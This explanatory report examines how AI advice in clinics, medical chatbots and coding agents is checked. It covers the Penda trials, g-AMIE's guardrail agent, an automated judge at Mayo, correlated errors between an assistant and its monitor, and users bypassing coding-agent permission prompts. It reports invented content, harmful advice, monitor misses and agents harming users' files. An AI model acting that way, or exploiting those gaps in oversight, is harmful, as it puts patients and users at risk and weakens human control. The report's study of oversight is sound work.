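The audit covers July to September 2024, when clinicians still had to press a button to get advice. Thirty Kenyan physicians read the records of 1,469 visits and compared the notes written before the advice with the final notes. In every visit, the clinician had asked for the "comprehensive" response, which ran to several paragraphs. That response made up about 11% of uses in those months in the logs that Obong’o and colleagues analysed, and most clinicians chose a one-paragraph summary instead. Clinicians may have treated the shorter advice differently.

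The physicians had a safety concern about the first draft of the notes in 547 visits (37%), most often because of an inappropriate drug. They rated the advice as consistent with local guidelines in 99% of responses and as helpful in 86%, but found invented or inaccurate content in 3.4%. For example, one response expanded "FGC", which the clinician had used for "fair general condition", as "female genital circumcision".

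Even so, clinicians changed nothing in response to the advice in 917 visits (62%). They went ahead with a potentially harmful plan in 420 visits, and AI Consult had given them helpful guidance in 362 of those.

The advice itself was potentially harmful in 115 visits (7.8%), and the physicians considered the concern major in 37 of them. This is how often clinicians took up harmful advice, and how often changes prompted by AI Consult made a risky draft safer:

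| | Fully | Partly | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk in the first draft removed | 67 | 51 | 118 |
| Harmful advice adopted | 25 | 42 | 67 |

The audit's abstract misreports the first row. It states that AI Consult "fully mitigated" the initial risk in 118 visits, or 12.1% of those in which clinicians amended their notes. Clinicians amended 552 records, so the 118 visits, which include partial improvements, make up 21.4% of them. The 12.1% corresponds to 67 visits, which is coincidentally also the number in which harmful advice reached the final notes.

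On these figures, AI Consult reduced risk more often than it increased it, but a simple count gives a missed referral the same weight as a slightly wrong dose.

### Did clinicians follow bad advice more readily?

Agweyu and colleagues calculate that clinicians acted on 22% of the beneficial advice and 58% of the harmful advice, which would be a serious problem for any monitor.

However, the two percentages measure different things. The 58% is the share of harmful responses that were at least partly reflected in the final notes (67 of 115). The 22% appears to be the share of risky first drafts that became safer (118 of 547), and a clinician can take some good advice without removing the risk. It might be fairer to compare the 58% with the 38% of all responses that led to any change in the notes, which would reduce the gap from 36 percentage points to 20.

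Some of the remaining gap may come from what the physicians counted as harmful. When the researchers reviewed the major cases, most involved omissions, such as endorsing a wrong test or treatment that was already in the clinician's draft. A clinician "adopts" such an endorsement by doing nothing, while adopting good advice may mean rewriting a prescription and explaining the change to the patient. If many of the 115 cases were of this kind, the 58% partly reflects people's ordinary tendency to leave a plan unchanged. Some of the 67 errors would then have happened without AI Consult, although its approval may have stopped clinicians from reconsidering.

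In other cases AI Consult did introduce the error. In one published example, a clinician followed its harmful recommendation and prescribed an antibiotic inappropriately.

Taken at face value, the ratings suggest that clinicians would have done better to follow all the advice. They had helpful guidance for about 480 risky drafts and used it to reduce the risk in 118. Following all the harmful advice would have added at most 48 cases to the 67. But only one physician rated most of the records, and a single physician contributed 10 of the 37 major concerns.

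The audit also had no comparison group. Clinicians may have pressed the button mainly for difficult patients, and some may already have been planning the changes that the physicians credited to AI Consult. Penda's quality team checked follow-up records and incident reports for the visits with harmful advice and found no patient who had been harmed, but those sources would miss a patient who got worse and went elsewhere.

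### The randomised trial

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial of the second version of AI Consult, which checks notes automatically. The trial ran from 22 April to 16 July 2025 in all 16 clinics. The researchers randomly assigned 52 clinical officers to work with the tool and 51 to work without it.

The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days. This included returning to primary care with unresolved symptoms, needing unplanned higher-level care, and suffering a safety event such as a missed diagnosis, an inappropriate prescription or death. Research assistants phoned patients on days 3 and 14 without knowing which group each patient's clinician was in. A panel of six Kenyan family physicians then decided which reported events counted.

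Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) whose clinicians had AI Consult and for 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) whose clinicians did not. After adjustment for differences between clinics and between clinicians, the odds of treatment failure were 23% lower with AI Consult (odds ratio 0.77, 95% interval 0.55 to 1.08). The data are therefore compatible with anything from a large benefit to a slight harm. The researchers estimated from their model that AI Consult led to five fewer failures per 1,000 patients, with a range from 13 fewer to one more.

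The raw percentages lean towards harm but the adjusted ratio leans towards benefit, so readers could get opposite impressions depending on which they saw. The University of Birmingham's press release *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* gave the raw percentages, while Michigan Public's radio report *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (2026) gave a 23% decrease. Both reported that the difference was not statistically significant.

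### How the raw and adjusted results can disagree

The two groups of patients were unevenly spread across the clinics. At Zimmerman, the busiest, 1,088 patients saw a clinician with AI Consult and 401 saw one without. At Pipeline, the numbers were 90 and 585. If patients at some clinics are sicker, or more likely to come back, a group with more patients from those clinics will have more failures even if the tool has no effect.

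Here is an invented example with two clinics. In both, the tool cuts treatment failures by a quarter.

| | Clinic A | Clinic B | Both clinics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the tool | 80 of 2,000 (4%) | 40 of 4,000 (1%) | 120 of 6,000 (2.0%) |
| With the tool | 120 of 4,000 (3%) | 15 of 2,000 (0.75%) | 135 of 6,000 (2.25%) |

The combined figures make the tool look harmful because two-thirds of its patients came from the clinic where treatment fails more often, an example of *Simpson's paradox*. The adjustment removes this problem by, roughly, comparing patients within each clinic. It also allows for differences between clinicians, since one clinician with many patients and many failures can shift a raw total considerably.

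The adjusted ratio is therefore the better estimate, and it came from the trial's main analysis, but it is fragile. There were 196 treatment failures among 103 clinicians, fewer than two each on average, so the model had little information to separate the tool's effect from differences between clinicians. The estimates favoured AI Consult at 14 of the 16 clinics, but these aren't 14 separate confirmations, because the model pulls each clinic's estimate towards the overall average.

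The trial found no sign that AI Consult caused serious harm. Fourteen patients in the AI Consult group died or were hospitalised, compared with 17 in the control group, and independent reviewers linked none of these events to the tool. There were so few events that the uncertainty interval still includes almost a doubling of the odds of death or hospitalisation, and Agweyu and colleagues warn that the result does not prove care was equally safe with and without the tool.

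### Better notes, similar prescriptions

The panel also graded the notes from 2,000 visits. Clinicians with AI Consult did better on all three measures, with odds ratios of 1.74 for an appropriate diagnosis, 1.68 for a comprehensive note and 1.71 for an appropriate treatment plan. If half of the notes written without AI Consult were graded good, an odds ratio of 1.7 would raise that share to about 63% with it.

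According to the University of Birmingham, the graders did not know which clinicians had used AI Consult. But the software let clinicians copy its suggestions into the record, so some of the better notes may contain sentences the model wrote. A grader cannot tell from such a sentence whether the clinician explained the suggestion to the patient or acted on it.

Prescriptions are a better guide to what patients received, and they hardly differed between the groups. Among patients with a temperature of at least 38°C, clinicians prescribed antibiotics to 76% with AI Consult and 79% without. They made the correct decision about antibiotics, which sometimes meant withholding them, for 42% of these patients with the tool and 46% without. Six of the 30 patients who got malaria drugs in the AI Consult group had no positive test, compared with seven of 29 in the control group. Clinicians with the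 tool were also no more likely to diagnose malnutrition in young children or high blood pressure.

These comparisons involve far fewer patients than the whole trial. The odds ratio for correct antibiotic use was 0.86, with an interval from 0.48 to 1.55, so AI Consult could have improved prescribing noticeably without the trial detecting it. With an almost identical tool, Korom and colleagues had found 13% fewer treatment errors in the notes, but these prescriptions don't confirm a similar improvement.

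Antibiotics cost slightly less with AI Consult, averaging $3.71 per patient compared with $3.85 without it. The adjusted saving was 15 cents, with an interval from 4 to 25 cents. Agweyu and colleagues suggest that clinicians may have chosen cheaper antibiotics, but they had not planned the cost analysis in advance. Running the model cost 4 cents per patient, excluding engineering, maintenance and other costs of ownership.

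AI Consult also added little time to visits. The median visit lasted 11 minutes in both groups, whereas in the earlier study clinicians with alerts took more than three minutes longer.

### What happened after 1,000 red alerts

The panel reviewed 1,000 red alerts from the trial and judged both the advice and the clinician's response. It rated the advice as safe and appropriate in 918 cases, or 91.8%. The paper's flow diagram gives enough counts to show how clinicians responded to sound and unsound advice:

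| Panel's rating of the advice | Alerts | Fully followed | Partly followed | Not followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe and appropriate | 918 | 180 (20%) | 532 (58%) | 206 (22%) |
| Neutral | 40 | 6 (15%) | 25 (63%) | 9 (23%) |
| Unsafe or inappropriate | 42 | 9 (21%) | 16 (38%) | 17 (40%) |
| All | 1,000 | 195 (19.5%) | 573 (57.3%) | 232 (23.2%) |

If preventing an error takes full compliance with sound advice, 180 of the 1,000 alerts could have prevented one. If partial compliance is enough, the number rises to 712. The true number depends on which parts of the advice clinicians left out. When an alert advises stopping a dangerous drug and ordering a blood test, for example, stopping the drug probably deals with the main problem, but the test alone does not.

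The calculation also leaves out errors that never triggered a red alert, so it doesn't fully measure interception. It ends with the clinician's response and doesn't measure whether the patient benefited.

In the trial, clinicians rejected 40% of the unsafe advice and 22% of the sound advice, the opposite of the pattern the audit seemed to find. The 40% figure is rough because there were only 42 unsafe alerts, but the difference between the trial and the audit makes sense if some of the "harmful advice" in the audit was approval of an existing plan. A red alert objects to something in the notes, so a clinician normally has to make a change to follow it, whether the advice is good or bad.

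The panel considered 716 of the 1,000 responses unjustified. In 487 of those 716, the clinician had followed part of the advice, so the total does not mean that clinicians ignored most warnings. The panel usually disapproved when a clinician did not follow the model's advice in full. It approved of 180 of the 195 clinicians who complied fully, 86 of the 573 who complied partly and 18 of the 232 who did not comply.

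The panel may have been right, given how highly it rated the advice. But physicians who have just approved a list of recommendations may find it hard to excuse a clinician for leaving one out. The treating clinician may also have had a reason that they didn't record in the notes, such as a patient who may have refused a test or couldn't pay for it.

Clinicians complied at least partly with more than three-quarters of red alerts, so they had not gone back to largely ignoring them as they had in the first month of the earlier study. The researchers added no incentives or enforcement for the trial, but Penda continued its usual audits and performance feedback.

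### Why patients may not have done better

The trial was too small to detect a realistic benefit. Agweyu and colleagues designed it to detect a halving of treatment failures, from 2% to 1%, which was an optimistic effect size. They write that failures were rarer than they had anticipated, but the control group's failure rate was 2.0%, the rate they had planned for.

If treatment failures fell by 13%, as treatment errors did in the earlier study, the rate would drop from 2.0% to about 1.75%. Detecting that difference would take roughly 130,000 patients, according to a standard calculation that uses the trial's own allowance for similarities among patients of the same clinician. Bilal Mateen, an author of the trial and chief AI officer at PATH, the health organisation that sponsored it, gave Michigan Public a figure of about 139,000. The researchers considered extending the trial to measure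 hospital admissions and deaths, but decided against it when simulations showed they would need more than 100,000 patients.

Some benefits could also have taken longer than two weeks to show. Vyonne Njeri, a clinical officer at Penda, told Michigan Public about a four-month-old boy who had a fever and a stuffy nose. A yellow alert flagged his raised heart rate, so Njeri listened to his heart and heard a murmur, and a specialist later confirmed a heart defect. Njeri said the boy would have gone home without the alert. His cold might well have cleared up within 14 days, and the trial would then have recorded no treatment failure.

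Many other patients would have recovered under either plan, as Alastair Denniston, another author, points out in the University of Birmingham release.

Agweyu and colleagues also suggest that Penda's standards were already high, which left less room for improvement. This is hard to reconcile with the earlier study, in which physicians found treatment errors in 57% of visits without alerts. Both can be true only if most of those errors make no difference to the patient within two weeks. Even if such errors had caused every treatment failure in the trial's control group, fewer than one error in 25 would have led to a failure.

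Spillover between colleagues could also have hidden a benefit. Clinicians in the two groups worked side by side, and a software fault briefly gave some of the control group access to AI Consult, affecting 45 visits. Many of the clinicians had presumably used it before. Every clinic had the first version in 2024, and about half of the clinicians saw alerts from the second version in the earlier study, which ended four days before the trial began. If they had already learned from the tool, the trial would underestimate how much it helps clinicians who have never used it. However, the two groups' notes still differed clearly, so spillover can't have removed the contrast altogether.

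Optional use probably weakened the effect as well, since clinicians fully followed only one red alert in five. Penda's clinicians will also be free to ignore the alerts outside a trial, so this is a reason to expect a smaller benefit in practice rather than to doubt that the trial measured the right thing.

Mateen calls the results "reassuring but also sobering" and is working to bring the tool to health systems around the world. Jonathan Chen, a Stanford physician who had no part in the trial, praised it for going beyond simulated tests. Nicholas Okumu, a surgeon and AI researcher at Kenyatta National Hospital, warned that even approved AI can cause harm and needs continued oversight.

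The Gates Foundation funded the trial. Two of the authors hold stock options in Penda. OpenAI gave Penda computing credits and technical advice for developing AI Consult but had no role in the trial.

### When the reviewer has also seen the patient

AI Consult may also have improved the notes much more than the care. The graders at Penda could not check this because they saw only the records. A study in Kano, Nigeria, used reviewers who had examined the patients themselves.

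In *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?*, Abaluck, Pless and colleagues (2026) worked with 21 community health workers at two private clinics. A health worker saw each patient, wrote a plan, received feedback from a language model and revised the plan. A physician then examined the same patient independently and provided the actual treatment. The physician later rated both versions of the health worker's plan without knowing which was which.

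The health workers changed their prescriptions for 54% of patients after the feedback, and in 95% of visits they reported that it had helped them provide better care. However, the physicians found an error in 64% of the original plans and 63% of the revised ones. Revised plans were slightly less likely to leave out a drug the patient needed, but the number of tests that the physicians considered useless rose from 8.0 to 10.2 per 100 patients.

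Academic physicians reviewed the records of 59 of these patients, and by their ratings the share of plans with an error fell by 16 percentage points after the feedback. But the physicians who had examined the same 59 patients put the fall at 4 points, which was not statistically significant.

After the feedback, health workers ordered fewer malaria tests that would have come back negative, but more such tests for anaemia and urinary infections. They did not detect significantly more cases of any of the three conditions. They followed about a third of the recommendations, and were only slightly better than chance at choosing those that brought their plans closer to the physician's.

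The academic reviewers may still have been right. Abaluck and colleagues picked the 59 patients because the physicians' ratings of their plans showed serious harm or a large change, and much of the disagreement was about people with uncontrolled high blood pressure. The academics had more training and may have judged the long-term risks better. Or the physicians who had met the patients may have had good reason to doubt that more aggressive treatment would work.

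The results may not carry over fully to Penda, whose clinical officers treat their own patients. The Nigerian health workers knew their plans would not affect anyone's care, and many of the patients had problems beyond the workers' usual scope. But the reviewers who saw large gains in Kano had only the records, as Penda's reviewers did, which is a reason for caution about the better grades at Penda.

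Incomplete notes explain only part of the weak result in Kano. When Abaluck and colleagues gave the model the symptoms the physician had recorded, its feedback improved, but it closed only a small fraction of the gap between the health workers' plans and the physicians'.

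## Medical chat assistants with a supervising model inside

At Penda and in Kano, a health worker could discard the language model's bad advice before it reached the patient. A chatbot that talks to patients directly lacks this check, so several developers have added a second model that monitors the conversation and can change a reply before the patient sees it. Software applies the corrections, so the heeding rate is close to 100% by design. The benefit then depends on how many bad replies the monitor detects and whether its corrections are right.

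### Polaris, an early design

Hippocratic AI, a US company, described a voice system of this kind in *Polaris* (2024). One main model conducts the conversation, and several specialist models give it context for particular tasks, such as explaining laboratory results. Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues write in *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (2025) that one specialist monitors the dialogue for safety problems. They describe the system as doing relatively low-risk work, such as calling patients after they leave hospital or checking that they take their medicine.

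In the 2024 evaluation, Polaris came close to licensed US nurses in ratings of bedside manner, medical safety and patient education, and did better on some measures. But those ratings cover the whole system, so they don't show how many errors the specialist models caught or how the main model would have done alone.

The company has since added many more monitors. *Perfecting Human-AI Interaction at Clinical Scale* (2026) describes over thirty supervisor models. They check for overdoses and for over-the-counter drugs that are unsafe with a patient's condition, verify identity, and decide when to escalate a high-risk case. Some guide the main model during the conversation, and others make the system pause and verify before a sensitive action.

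Adding monitors covers more kinds of error but also creates more chances for a false alarm. If thirty monitors each wrongly and independently flagged 1% of sound replies, about 26% of sound replies would set off at least one of them. The real share should be lower because an overdose check, for example, is unlikely to flag a reply about booking an appointment. Still, the number of monitors is a poor guide to safety unless their miss and false-alarm rates are also known.

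### How guardrailed AMIE checks each reply

AMIE (Articulate Medical Intelligence Explorer) is Google's system for medical conversations. Vedadi and colleagues built a version called guardrailed AMIE, or g-AMIE, which takes a patient's history but leaves all individual medical advice to a physician. They define individual advice as either a diagnosis based on the patient's own symptoms, history or test results, or a recommendation of treatment, tests, referrals or lifestyle changes tailored to the patient.

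A dialogue agent asks about the complaint and the patient's history, makes a hidden list of possible diagnoses, and asks further questions to narrow the list. It then summarises what the patient has said and invites corrections. Before each reply goes out, a separate guardrail agent checks it against the definition of advice and a set of examples. If the guardrail agent finds advice, it rewrites the reply, with at most three attempts per turn to avoid keeping the patient waiting.

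The dialogue agent already has instructions not to give advice, but Vedadi and colleagues thought these were not enough, since worried patients press for answers and a model tuned to be helpful may give them. When an actor playing a patient asked about cancer, g-AMIE acknowledged the worry but replied, "I can't provide a diagnosis or discuss specific possibilities at this time".

After the chat, a third agent writes a clinical note and drafts a message to the patient with a diagnosis and next steps. A physician reads both alongside the full transcript, edits them, and either approves the message or asks for a follow-up consultation. The physician can do this any time after the chat, so nobody has to watch it live.

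### Sixty simulated consultations

Vedadi and colleagues tested the system with actors who played patients in 60 written scenarios. The actors played each scenario three times by text chat, once with g-AMIE, once with one of 20 early-career primary care physicians, and once with one of 20 nurse practitioners or physician assistants, who in the US often work under a physician's oversight. The clinicians were also barred from giving advice, and they wrote the same kind of note and message as g-AMIE. Twenty physicians with more experience reviewed the drafts without knowing who or what had written them, and 19 other physicians rated the results.

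| | g-AMIE | Nurse practitioners and physician assistants | Early-career physicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consultations without individual advice | 90.0% | 91.7% | 71.7% |
| Consultations that definitely contained advice | 0% | 5% | 15% |
| First-listed diagnosis correct | 81.7% | 63.3% | 53.3% |
| Good overall quality after review | 68.3% | 43.3% | 35.0% |
| Draft message approved, with or without edits | 93.3% | 93.3% | 80.0% |

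g-AMIE broke the restriction in 6 consultations, the nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 5, and the physicians in 17. The difference between 6 and 5 means little, especially since only one rater judged each consultation and the restriction's boundary is unclear. When three raters labelled 1,309 turns from older AMIE conversations, they agreed on only 80%. In one borderline case, g-AMIE suggested that a patient keep a more detailed log of blood pressure readings. In a clearer breach, a physician told a pregnant patient on epilepsy medication that they would order blood work because the dose needed adjusting.

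These figures don't isolate the effect of the guardrail agent. They compare g-AMIE, which had a second model checking every reply, with clinicians whose replies no one checked. The dialogue agent's own instructions also contributed to the 90%. Physicians are used to telling patients what they think is wrong, and those in the study had no training in withholding it. Vedadi and colleagues warn against using the results to judge how clinicians would perform in real practice.

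g-AMIE's histories were more thorough. It covered 64% of the warning symptoms listed for each scenario, compared with 40% and 52% in the two groups of clinicians. Its plans included only 38.5% of the recommended next steps, but the clinicians' plans included even fewer, at 33–34%. A Gemini model, from the same family as g-AMIE, scored the first-listed diagnoses and the plans against an answer key. That could favour g-AMIE, but the physician raters also preferred its diagnoses and plans.

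### What the physicians' edits did

The reviewing physicians believed about 40% of the sections, across all three groups, needed clinically significant changes. But their edits improved g-AMIE's diagnoses in only 7% of scenarios and made them worse in 22%. Their edits improved the diagnoses in 20% of the early-career physicians' drafts and 17% of those by nurse practitioners and physician assistants. In g-AMIE's plans, the edits tended to weaken the choice of tests and strengthen the follow-up advice. The independent raters thought the physicians had failed to edit the patient message appropriately in 43% of g-AMIE's cases.

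Vedadi and colleagues suggest that regression towards the mean may be part of the explanation. g-AMIE's diagnoses started out better, so a change had more room to make them worse. Reviewers also shortened g-AMIE's long notes, often by deleting the reasons for a diagnosis, which may have lowered the raters' scores.

Other edits were useful in ways the ratings may not have reflected. The reviewing physicians added advice about when a patient needed more urgent care, and they consistently corrected invented details. Invented details were about as common in g-AMIE's notes as misremembered details were in the clinicians' notes. On this evidence, the physicians were more useful for catching particular mistakes than for providing a second diagnosis.

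The experiment can't show whether physicians would defer to a draft they knew came from an AI, because the reviewers didn't know the source, as physicians would in real use. *From model failure to system harm* (Sebin and Sebin, 2026) cites a randomised study of 457 clinicians in which systematically biased AI lowered diagnostic accuracy by 11.3 percentage points. Showing clinicians an explanation of the AI's output did not significantly reduce this loss. A physician's signature is therefore weak evidence that someone has checked the draft independently.

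### AMIE with real patients

In 2025, AMIE took histories from real patients at a primary care practice of Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) reports on 100 adults who chatted with it up to five days before an urgent care appointment. Unlike g-AMIE, this version told patients about possible diagnoses and presented them as matters to discuss with their doctor. A physician watched every chat live through a video call with screen sharing.

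The supervisor had to stop the chat if the patient or others were at immediate risk of harm, the AI caused significant distress, the conversation could lead to clinical harm, or the patient asked to stop. No supervisor stopped any of the 100 chats. On three occasions, the supervisor made remarks to the patient during or just after the chat: once to ask about symptoms to rule out an emergency, once to explain when to seek emergency care, and once to correct AMIE's claim that a past operation was still to come.

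*The Lancet* published the study in October 2026, according to Google's announcement, *Study in The Lancet suggests AI could improve patient-physician relationships* (Schaekermann, 2026). *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (Live Well News, 2026) reports that supervisors corrected or supplemented at most six chats, including one in which AMIE made up a statement. The 98 patients in that title are only those who also kept their appointment.

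Supervisors stopped none of the 100 chats, which is compatible with a true stop rate of up to about 3%. The patients were also at fairly low risk, because clinic staff had already ruled out emergencies and the study excluded known pregnancies and mental health complaints. It therefore didn't test anything like the crisis alerts in ChatGPT Health. The count also depends on supervisors noticing problems, and people are bad at watching for rare events, as Bainbridge warned. Clinicians who had seen the transcript or summary before the appointment gave 44 survey responses, one of which rated preparing with AMIE as somewhat harmful.

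Supervisors also spoke to every patient straight after the chat and corrected any errors they had noticed. The study therefore supports the safety of AMIE when a physician supervises it, but shows little about how patients would fare if they acted on its replies alone. It also had no comparison group. *Collaborating on a nationwide randomized study of AI in real-world virtual care* (Schaekermann and Chen, 2026) announced a larger study with Included Health, a virtual care company.

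### How often an automated judge agrees with physicians

Live supervision by physicians is too expensive for a chatbot with many users, so a model that can recognise bad answers is an attractive alternative. Collaco, Wood and colleagues (2026), in *Development and Clinical Validation of an Automated LLM Judge*, tested such a model at the Mayo Clinic, a US hospital group. The judge rated 1,285 exchanges between 112 surgical patients and AIVA, an assistant that answers questions about preparing for and recovering from procedures. It rated them afterwards and changed no replies, much like a monitor in shadow mode.

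Two physicians rated each exchange independently and settled disagreements by discussion, with a third physician if necessary. The judge followed the same scheme, first assessing whether the question was within AIVA's scope, then whether AIVA had answered or declined it properly.

| | Judge passed it | Judge flagged it |
|---|---|---|
| Physicians rated the response correct (928) | 878 | 50 |
| Physicians rated the response incorrect (357) | 35 | 322 |

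The judge missed 9.8% of incorrect responses and wrongly flagged 5.4% of correct ones. Collaco and colleagues report a sensitivity of 94.6%, but this is the share of correct responses that the judge recognised as correct. Its sensitivity to errors was 90.2%.

About 87% of the judge's flags were right, but only about a quarter would have been if AIVA had erred in 2% of exchanges instead of 28%. The physicians also counted incomplete answers and needless referrals to emergency services as incorrect, so the 28% is not a rate of dangerous advice.

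In half of the 50 false alarms, the judge flagged the answer as incomplete or too vague, for example because AIVA had not addressed the exact timing or technique the patient asked about. In another ten, it flagged emergency advice as generic or overcautious. Some of these look like reasonable differences of opinion. The 35 misses are more worrying, because in 23 of them the judge approved a faulty answer to a question that AIVA was meant to handle.

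The judge had a narrow task, a detailed rubric and approved clinical guidance to consult. Models do less well with broader standards. Collaco and colleagues cite a 2026 study of answers to community health workers' questions, in which the best automated judge matched human evaluators on only four of eleven criteria.

### When the monitor shares the assistant's mistakes

AIVA and its judge both run on Gemini 2.5 Flash. If one copy of a model wrongly advises that patients can keep taking a certain drug before surgery, a second copy may make the same error and approve the advice. Their errors are then *correlated*, meaning that the judge is more likely to be wrong when the assistant is wrong.

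Suppose the assistant would get a question wrong with probability *p* and the monitor, answering by itself, with probability *q*. If ρ is the correlation between their errors, the chance that both are wrong is:

both wrong = pq + ρ√(p(1 − p)q(1 − q))

If the assistant and the supervising model are each wrong on 10% of questions and their errors are independent, both are wrong on 1% of questions. A correlation of 0.3 between their errors raises that to 3.7%. A correlation of 1 raises it to 10%, and the supervising model then catches none of the assistant's errors.

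An assistant and its monitor can make the same mistakes because they share training or rely on the same evidence. If both read the same outdated leaflet, for example, they can make the same mistake even if different companies built them. Language models used as judges may also favour text written by themselves or by related models. As with AI Consult, no monitor can use a symptom missing from the text it reads.

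The Mayo judge's 9.8% miss rate already reflects any correlation between its errors and AIVA's, because Collaco and colleagues measured it on AIVA's own errors. They can't tell how much of the miss rate came from the shared model. To find out, they could run a judge from another model family on the same exchanges and see whether it caught the 35 errors the first judge missed. The Mayo judge did catch nine in ten errors despite sharing a model with AIVA. It had a knowledge base beyond the passages AIVA had retrieved, and a model may not need better medical knowledge than the assistant's to notice that an answer is incomplete. The risk of underestimating the miss rate is greater when developers measure it on planted errors or another assistant's mistakes, then assume the same rate for their own assistant.

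g-AMIE's guardrail agent is less exposed to this problem, even though the whole system runs on Gemini 2.0 Flash, because it only has to recognise advice. A model with a false belief about a drug can still see that "stop taking it" is an instruction. By the same token, the guardrail agent provides little protection against a poor history or a wrong diagnosis in the note. Those errors are left to the physician, who may inherit them. In one case, g-AMIE's note overlooked the patient's pain in the upper right abdomen and therefore rated gallbladder inflammation as less likely. A physician who relied on the note and skipped the transcript could easily have agreed.

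### What the restriction costs

Patients who talk to g-AMIE have to wait for a physician before they learn what might be wrong. In Boston, AMIE immediately gave patients a list of up to seven possible diagnoses. The list included the final diagnosis for 90% of patients, but the first suggestion was right for only 56%. Withholding the list would have spared many patients a wrong first guess, but it would also have denied most of them useful possibilities to consider before the appointment.

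Delay matters most in an emergency. Taken literally, Vedadi and colleagues' definition of advice would include telling a particular patient to go to hospital now, so a system in ordinary use would need an exception for emergencies. AIVA has one, a set list of symptoms for which it should direct patients to emergency care.

The restriction also moves work to the physician. Reviewing a g-AMIE case took about 40% less physician time than a full consultation by text, but the consultation time comes from an earlier study, and typing is a slow way to consult. Reviewers rejected the draft message and asked for a follow-up in 6.7% of cases. If each follow-up took as long as a full consultation, the saving would fall to about 33%. Reviewing g-AMIE's notes took slightly longer than reviewing the clinicians' notes, probably because g-AMIE's were wordier. The physicians said in interviews that editing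 took considerable effort.

Closer supervision takes more of physicians' time. Alan, a French health company, requires a physician to rate every reply from its chatbot Mo within 15 minutes, according to Brodeur and colleagues. Their own study needed a physician throughout every chat, as well as the one who saw the patient afterwards.

Patients may also spend more time overall. *Generative AI for Establishing the Chief Complaint* describes a randomised trial in China of PreA, a chatbot that takes histories before specialist visits. Consultations averaged 3.14 minutes when patients had used PreA by themselves and 4.41 minutes without it, but the patients who used it had already spent about 3.5 minutes with the chatbot. PreA also suggested diagnoses and tests to the specialist, so the history alone may not explain the shorter consultations.

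A chatbot's report saves a physician time only if it arrives when the physician can use it. In 16 of the 60 cases for which clinicians in Boston returned a survey, they had no chance to read AMIE's transcript or summary before the appointment. Some complained that the material came outside their usual preparation time, so they had to review the same patient more than once.

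## Coding agents: human approval compared with an automatic reviewer

Having physicians approve everything an AI system does is expensive because their time is expensive. Coding agents avoid that cost by asking their own users for approval. A coding agent is an AI system that edits software files and runs commands on the user's computer, and it has traditionally asked permission before any command that might do damage. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users of the company's agent, Claude Code, approve 97% of these requests but reject 39% of the plans it presents for approval.

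The 97% approval rate doesn't by itself show that people are careless, because most commands are harmless and a perfect reviewer would approve nearly all of them too. The comparison with plans is more informative, because it shows that users do push back on some requests. A plan comes once or twice in a task, is written in ordinary language, and concerns what the user wants. Permission requests can come hundreds of times a day, and judging one may mean working out what a line of shell code would do to files elsewhere on the machine.

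A permission request is in effect an alarm that is almost always false. The students in Manzey and colleagues' experiment mostly ignored alarms when only one in ten was correct, and presumably far fewer than one in ten of a coding agent's requests should be refused.

Some developers admit that they don't read permission requests carefully. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, asked 107 software practitioners how they handle these requests and let them choose several answers. About 48% said they read them carefully, 34% skim them and 21% approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee said that having to click something every ten seconds defeats the purpose of a faster tool.

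People who are careful about code aren't necessarily careful about commands. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers for *From Delegation to Action Approval*, asking about seven kinds of agent action, such as reading secret files or running destructive commands. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% often approved at least one kind of action without a close look. The figure for the other developers was 67%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. This matters because a command can delete data or send a password elsewhere without leaving a trace in the code the developer later reads.

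Knowing about the dangers wasn't associated with more care either. Among developers who had heard of a security or privacy incident involving agents, 70% often approved some kind of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who had not. The association remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. This adjustment matters because heavy users may both hear about more incidents and approve more requests.

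### How people escape the prompts

Many users stop answering approval requests altogether. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without asking. Anthropic reports that 5% allow every shell command and another 43% allow any command that starts with the name of an interpreter such as Python, which is nearly as broad because a Python script can do almost anything its user can. If these are shares of all active users, as the wording suggests, almost everyone who wrote a rule effectively switched off the check.

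Users can also turn approval requests off directly. About 62% of them had used the mode that bypasses permissions or had clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions started in bypass mode.

OpenAI had already described the same habits among users of its agent, Codex, in April 2026. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that frustrated users switch to Full Access mode, where nothing on the computer restrains the agent, or approve commands they don't fully understand. Within OpenAI, a sizeable minority of users had allowed every command beginning with "python". One configuration file gave standing permission to launch Codex itself in "yolo" mode.

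*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents harming users' files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105. In 80 of them the user had set the agent to approve its own actions, and in 31 the approval request was uninformative (some reports had both problems). A request to run "python3 setup.py", for example, looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever the script contains. All 290 reports describe cases where something went wrong, so they can't show how often bypassing approval requests leads to harm.

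People who use bypass mode no longer review commands manually. An automatic reviewer should therefore be compared with what people actually do, which ranges from reading every command to reading none.

### What takes the user's place

Anthropic's replacement, auto mode, uses a separate model to evaluate each risky action before it runs. Anthropic released it as a research preview in March 2026 and to all users in July, according to its *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026), and in August made it the default for new sessions on its individual and team plans.

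Most actions never reach the reviewer model. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that the agent may freely read and search files, and may edit files inside the project folder, where the user can inspect and undo the changes. Shell commands, web requests and changes outside the project go to the reviewer. The user's narrow rules still apply, but auto mode sets aside broad ones such as "allow anything that starts with Python", because they would let the most dangerous commands skip the check.

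With Codex's Auto-review, the agent works inside a *sandbox*, a restricted area of the computer where it can do little harm, and a second agent reviews only its requests to act outside the sandbox. Trębacz and colleagues illustrate this with 10,000 actions from OpenAI's own use. Of these, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and 720 went to the reviewer, which approved 713.

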